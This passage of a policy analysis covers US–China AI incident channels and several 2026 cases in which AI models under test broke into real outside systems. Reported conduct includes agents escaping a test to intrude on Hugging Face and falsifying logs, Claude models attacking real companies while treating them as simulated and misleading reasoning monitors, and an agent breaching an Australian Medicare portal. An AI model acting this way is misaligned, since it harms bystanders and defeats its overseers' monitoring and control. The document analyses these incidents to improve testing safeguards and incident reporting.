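Most of these exercises came after a proposal to use them to reduce misunderstandings between rivals. OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) set out its suggestions in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, including crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and tabletop exercises. They argued that exercises between competitors, for example in Track II dialogues, could help each side understand the other's intentions. States could also learn about each other's emergency procedures, which would make a real shutdown easier to recognise.

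The two possible hosts named in the proposal are NATO's cyber defence centre, whose Locked Shields exercise drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The UN institute seems much better suited to bringing rivals together, since Russia and China would have little reason to trust an exercise run by a NATO centre.

Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that even simulations can be hard to organise where trust is low, and that it was unclear what would persuade some states to take part. They noted that the Chinese military had refused a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. They suggested that exercises could help rivals agree on the risks, which would make a hotline more useful. They also warned that officials who do not know what developers in their own country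 can do will struggle to reassure other governments, a problem that RAND Europe's players faced three years later.

The workshop did not discuss cyber risks because other forums were already dealing with them. This now looks like a significant gap, since cyberattacks are central to CISA's exercise, Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and the European sessions. In 2026 AI agents also escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such attacks are hard to attribute and may need a response within hours, so they would suit an exercise between rivals.

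The proposal has been only partly carried out. Tabletop exercises on AI have become common, but most involve a single country or friendly countries. American and Chinese experts have played through an AI accident in unofficial (Track II) talks, but no published account describes an official exercise involving both governments and their AI developers. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University was still calling for joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

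Robot Insurgency would suit a parallel exercise. Teams in Washington and Beijing, each including people from AI developers, could play the first turn with the same unidentified attacker hitting both countries. They could then compare whom they suspected and whom they would call. Neither side would have to reveal what its models can do. If each team blamed the other country for an attack that neither had made, both governments would have a reason to agree on a point of contact before a real attack.

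## AI tests that reached outside organisations in 2026

In 2026, some tests by AI developers were far more visible than a tabletop exercise because the models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have reported cases. These cases show how a government could mistake a test for an attack, but none shows a government doing so, because no victim was a rival state. They are also evidence of how much victims can find out for themselves and how long they may wait for an explanation.

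| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model was doing | Cybersecurity test | Cybersecurity tests | Research on medical spending |
| When it broke in | July | From April | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Anthropic, on 24 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When the victim heard from the developer | By 21 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic could not reach | 10 September |

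### An unidentified intruder at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and login credentials and left more than 17,000 events in the logs. The company first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then reconstructed the intrusion in hours using a freely downloadable model on its own computers. It reported the case to law enforcement but still did not know who was responsible.

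Hugging Face suggested the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards disabled, or a downloadable model without any. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. It had deliberately made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

Hugging Face had good evidence of what the intruder did, but its public account did not raise the possibility that the intrusion came from an escaped AI test. After July 2026, investigators are more likely to consider that possibility. This makes an honest explanation easier to believe, but it also lets real attackers falsely claim that their intrusion was a test.

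The models were looking for files with the answers to their test, which a foreign spy would have little reason to want. This was a clue that the intruder was not a spy, but an investigator would have had to know about the test to recognise it.

Tracing the traffic could have led an investigator to a bystander first, because the models relayed some of it through an account on an outside service. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* cites a Reuters report that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they were doing. In such a case the developer's own records may be the best evidence, and a rival government would have to decide whether to trust them.

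OpenAI needed weeks to establish the details. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the models involved. A week later it said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. On 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that an internal research model had been mainly responsible. These updates did not change the fact Hugging Face most needed to know, that the models that had broken in were OpenAI's.

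### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two victims the company could reach had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

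All four cases happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercises.

In Anthropic's tests, AI models treated real systems as part of an exercise, the reverse of the 1979 NORAD incident, in which a simulated attack was no longer marked as an exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and when automated scanners at real organisations installed it, the model took the scanners for part of the scenario.

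Anthropic at first thought the models had sincerely believed they were in a simulation, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation and concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of computer output from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the model in the test to judge that the output came from a real system. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Measurements of the model's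 internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure it was in a simulation than its written output indicated.

Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised an attack. An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. It kept going in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

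Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect a correct judgement, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real networks. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on related tests, which may partly explain why the improvement looks large. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning.

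The false label could also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic checked whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a test would have caught the incidents. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

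Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, so a false label does not explain the series of unauthorised actions that the model took online. A rival that traced such actions to a government institute would have had more reason to suspect the British state than one that traced them to a private company.

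### From the Medicare breach to the prime minister's office

An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking part in a hacking exercise, when it failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, which the magazine Information Age used to reconstruct what happened next.

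- **19 June:** The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and unpublished data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found in a review of billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September:** At 2.42 a.m., OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff see the email in the afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
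- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable, informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence, and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the remaining 9. Because most of the delay was at OpenAI, a better email address could have saved only a few days.

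The email called the problem a "security vulnerability" and said there was no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Services Australia initially rated the impact as low, which was reasonable if it was judging harm to data. But a foreign company's AI had run commands on a government server, and a rival government might have considered that serious even if the data were harmless.

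Publicity was another concern. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff saw news reports that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents, and wondered whether this one would be next. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A rival might want the same assurance, because publicity could push it to retaliate before it had checked the explanation.

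Australia is a US ally, and it learned about the breach from the company responsible. A rival that discovered a similar intrusion on the day it happened could have waited 83 days for an explanation. Asking about the intrusion, and giving the time and the server, might have shortened the wait, because OpenAI would then have known where to look. A channel between governments would therefore be more useful if it carried questions as well as warnings.

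### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, three years after their first high-level talks on the subject. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), official talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the American delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI, while the Chinese side considered the danger almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. In the spring of 2026, concern in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel. The Hugging Face incident gave the idea more support, and an article from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, cites the incident as a reason for sustained communication.

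Both governments confirmed the September agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l waterways* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI.

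The statements leave the most important details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would operate each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain what should happen after an alert. It reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings would help only if the sender already knew its model had caused the incident, and OpenAI did not record the Medicare breach until nearly two months after it happened.

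President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the main result on AI was an agreement that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Bessent did not mention the incident channel in that account. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China issued a statement promising more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA 'sob controle humano'* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation.

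The November agreement would not have covered any of the known incidents, because none involved a military decision. It might make governments slightly more likely to treat an attack that no human had ordered as an accident, if each believed that the other was keeping its promise. They would first have to establish that no human had ordered the attack, and that would be the main difficulty. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

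### What should trigger a warning

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government tells the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, suggests a low threshold, under which any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to systems in either country might count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

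In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose a threshold closer to Chan's. It would cover only incidents that endanger life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response, and would exclude gradual problems and clearly hostile acts by a state. Excluding hostile acts is awkward because a victim may not know at first whether an intrusion is one. They partly solve this by limiting messages to technical facts, so that a government could report an incident without assigning blame.

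In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that some incidents should trigger a warning before anyone has confirmed harm. These include the theft of a model, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. A developer may see that its model has escaped but be unable to see the damage that follows on other people's computers.

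The table applies these triggers to two of OpenAI's cases, as if the victims had been Chinese. The judgements involve some guesswork because the proposals don't define every term.

| Proposal | Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo, in VOA | Unauthorised access by an AI agent | Yes | Yes |
| Gomez and colleagues | Loss of control, even without confirmed harm | Probably | Arguable |
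| Elmgren and Koh | Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Arguable | No |
| Chan, in VOA | Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No |

Existing laws were written for other purposes, and most of their triggers require confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues note that one threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. Neither of OpenAI's cases came close to that threshold. The Hugging Face case might have met a separate SB 53 trigger for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

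The main objection to a low threshold is that frequent warnings would wear out the people who receive them, but the volume would probably be manageable. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as severe as the four it already knew about. Even if every large developer had several such cases a year, a small office could handle the notices. Elmgren and Koh want the two governments to use the channel routinely in any case. A low threshold for written notices and a higher one for urgent calls would allow this without night-time calls about minor incidents, such as one involving a statistics portal.

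A low threshold also has drawbacks that are harder to measure. A rival learns something from each notice about what the sender's models can do, and a government might fear that the rival would use a minor incident in an unrelated dispute. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on ten real and structured incidents and would have escalated five. A case involving military targeting was excluded immediately because existing rules exclude military uses. If the US–China channel had the same exclusion, it could leave out the incidents that each side would find most alarming.

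### Who should answer

The proposals also differ on whether soldiers or civilians should run the channel. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military hotline because automated cyberattacks and defences could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments often cut military contacts when relations worsen. They point out that calls on the existing US–Chinese defence line need 48 hours' notice, and that nobody in Beijing answered the leaders' hotline after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001.

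A civilian channel could handle most of the incidents seen so far, but an incident involving an AI system inside a nuclear command network would need an answer from the military within minutes. The victim may not know at first which kind of incident it faces, so staff on the civilian and military channels would need to share information. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose separate groups of civilian and military specialists under one standing dialogue. The groups would agree on definitions in advance and review incidents afterwards, much as the U.S. and Chinese navies and air forces do under an existing agreement on encounters at sea.

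Whoever answers will depend on developers for the facts, as the officials in RAND Europe's exercises did. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a common model for the AI channel, but Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?* that they carry news of governments' own actions. He argues that an AI version would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies. Triolo likewise thinks both countries first need to require their large developers to report serious incidents at home.

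It is also unclear which American agency would pass the report on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* lists nine US bodies with a relevant role and finds that none is clearly in charge of model testing or the diplomacy. China has a similar problem. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and the foreign ministry handle the diplomacy, supported by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and China's internet regulator. They think the two governments should open the channel without waiting for better domestic reporting, because building both could take years.

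### Rules for safer tests

Developers can reduce the risk without waiting for governments, most obviously by enforcing a test's isolation rather than relying on what the model has been told. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Staff should check every route out of the environment before each test, including any that a contractor set up, and watch the network while the test runs.

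Isolation would not have been enough in every case. OpenAI's cybersecurity test was supposed to be isolated, but its models got out anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's test used the internet on purpose, and an agent that researches medical spending needs some access to public websites. For tests that need the internet, developers could allow access only to approved sites and block attempts to log in or run commands elsewhere. This makes a test less realistic, because developers cannot see everything the model would do on an open network. To compensate, they could put copies of outside systems on their own network.

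The instructions should also state which systems the model may access. The instructions in Anthropic's four cases did not. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation supports this. Mythos 5's behaviour is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Organisers should also avoid using real companies' names for fictional targets and make sure the exercise can be solved using only the permitted systems.

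A test needs a way to stop, just as a military exercise does. In Anthropic's January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Giving models a reliable way to give up takes little effort, but some models will use it when a task is merely hard, and the developer will then learn less about what those models can do.

When a model reaches an outside system, the developer should be able to trace what it did. Developers can send test traffic through known internet addresses and keep logs where the model cannot change them. A cryptographic signature on the traffic would let a victim confirm which developer it came from. But if a model gets out by another route, its traffic may not carry the signature, so searchable records of every test matter more. OpenAI could have warned Australia much sooner if it had found the breach within days. Tracing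 shows whose model broke in but not whether a government asked for the attack.

Every developer should also know whom to call in its own government at any hour, and should have a contact in other countries where its models could cause trouble. A public inbox is a poor substitute for these contacts. If the other country is a rival, the developer's own government would probably have to pass the message on, which adds a delay but also makes that government answerable for its contents. The arrangement should cover tests, including those unrelated to cybersecurity. A reporting law that exempted tests would leave a gap much like the Vienna Document's exemption for snap exercises, and could miss incidents like those of 2026.

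The hardest rule to follow may be to give notice before all the facts are known. Lawyers will want to wait, and early explanations are often wrong. Anthropic notified the victims within three days of finding its first three cases, but later had to correct its explanation of the models' behaviour. It could have avoided the correction by reporting only what the models did. A first notice needs little more than the time, the systems affected, whose model it was and what the developer has done to stop it. On the first day, the only honest explanation is often that the incident is still under investigation. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that Jiang's proposed hotline would let a government say this, or say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised.

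A developer's explanation is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has found the intrusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an attack or an escaped test. Suppose also that half of developers whose test escaped would warn the victim before it noticed anything, but only 1% of attackers would. An early warning would then lower the government's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 2%.

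If the victim finds the intrusion first, the lack of a warning raises the chance that it was an attack to 66%. Suppose that 90% of the developers who gave no warning explain themselves once the victim complains, and that 40% of the attackers who gave no warning claim it was a test. An explanation then lowers the chance only to 47%, about where it started. The players in the Green-Land game were imagining a late explanation of this kind when they expected nobody to believe a claim that an incident was an accident.

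Attackers could adapt by taking what they wanted and then confessing early. A developer could make its notice harder to imitate by handing over the full record of what the model did and took, and letting an outside body inspect the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate their incidents. But a rival government might not trust an American evaluator, and a developer would be reluctant to show a Chinese one how its most capable models work.
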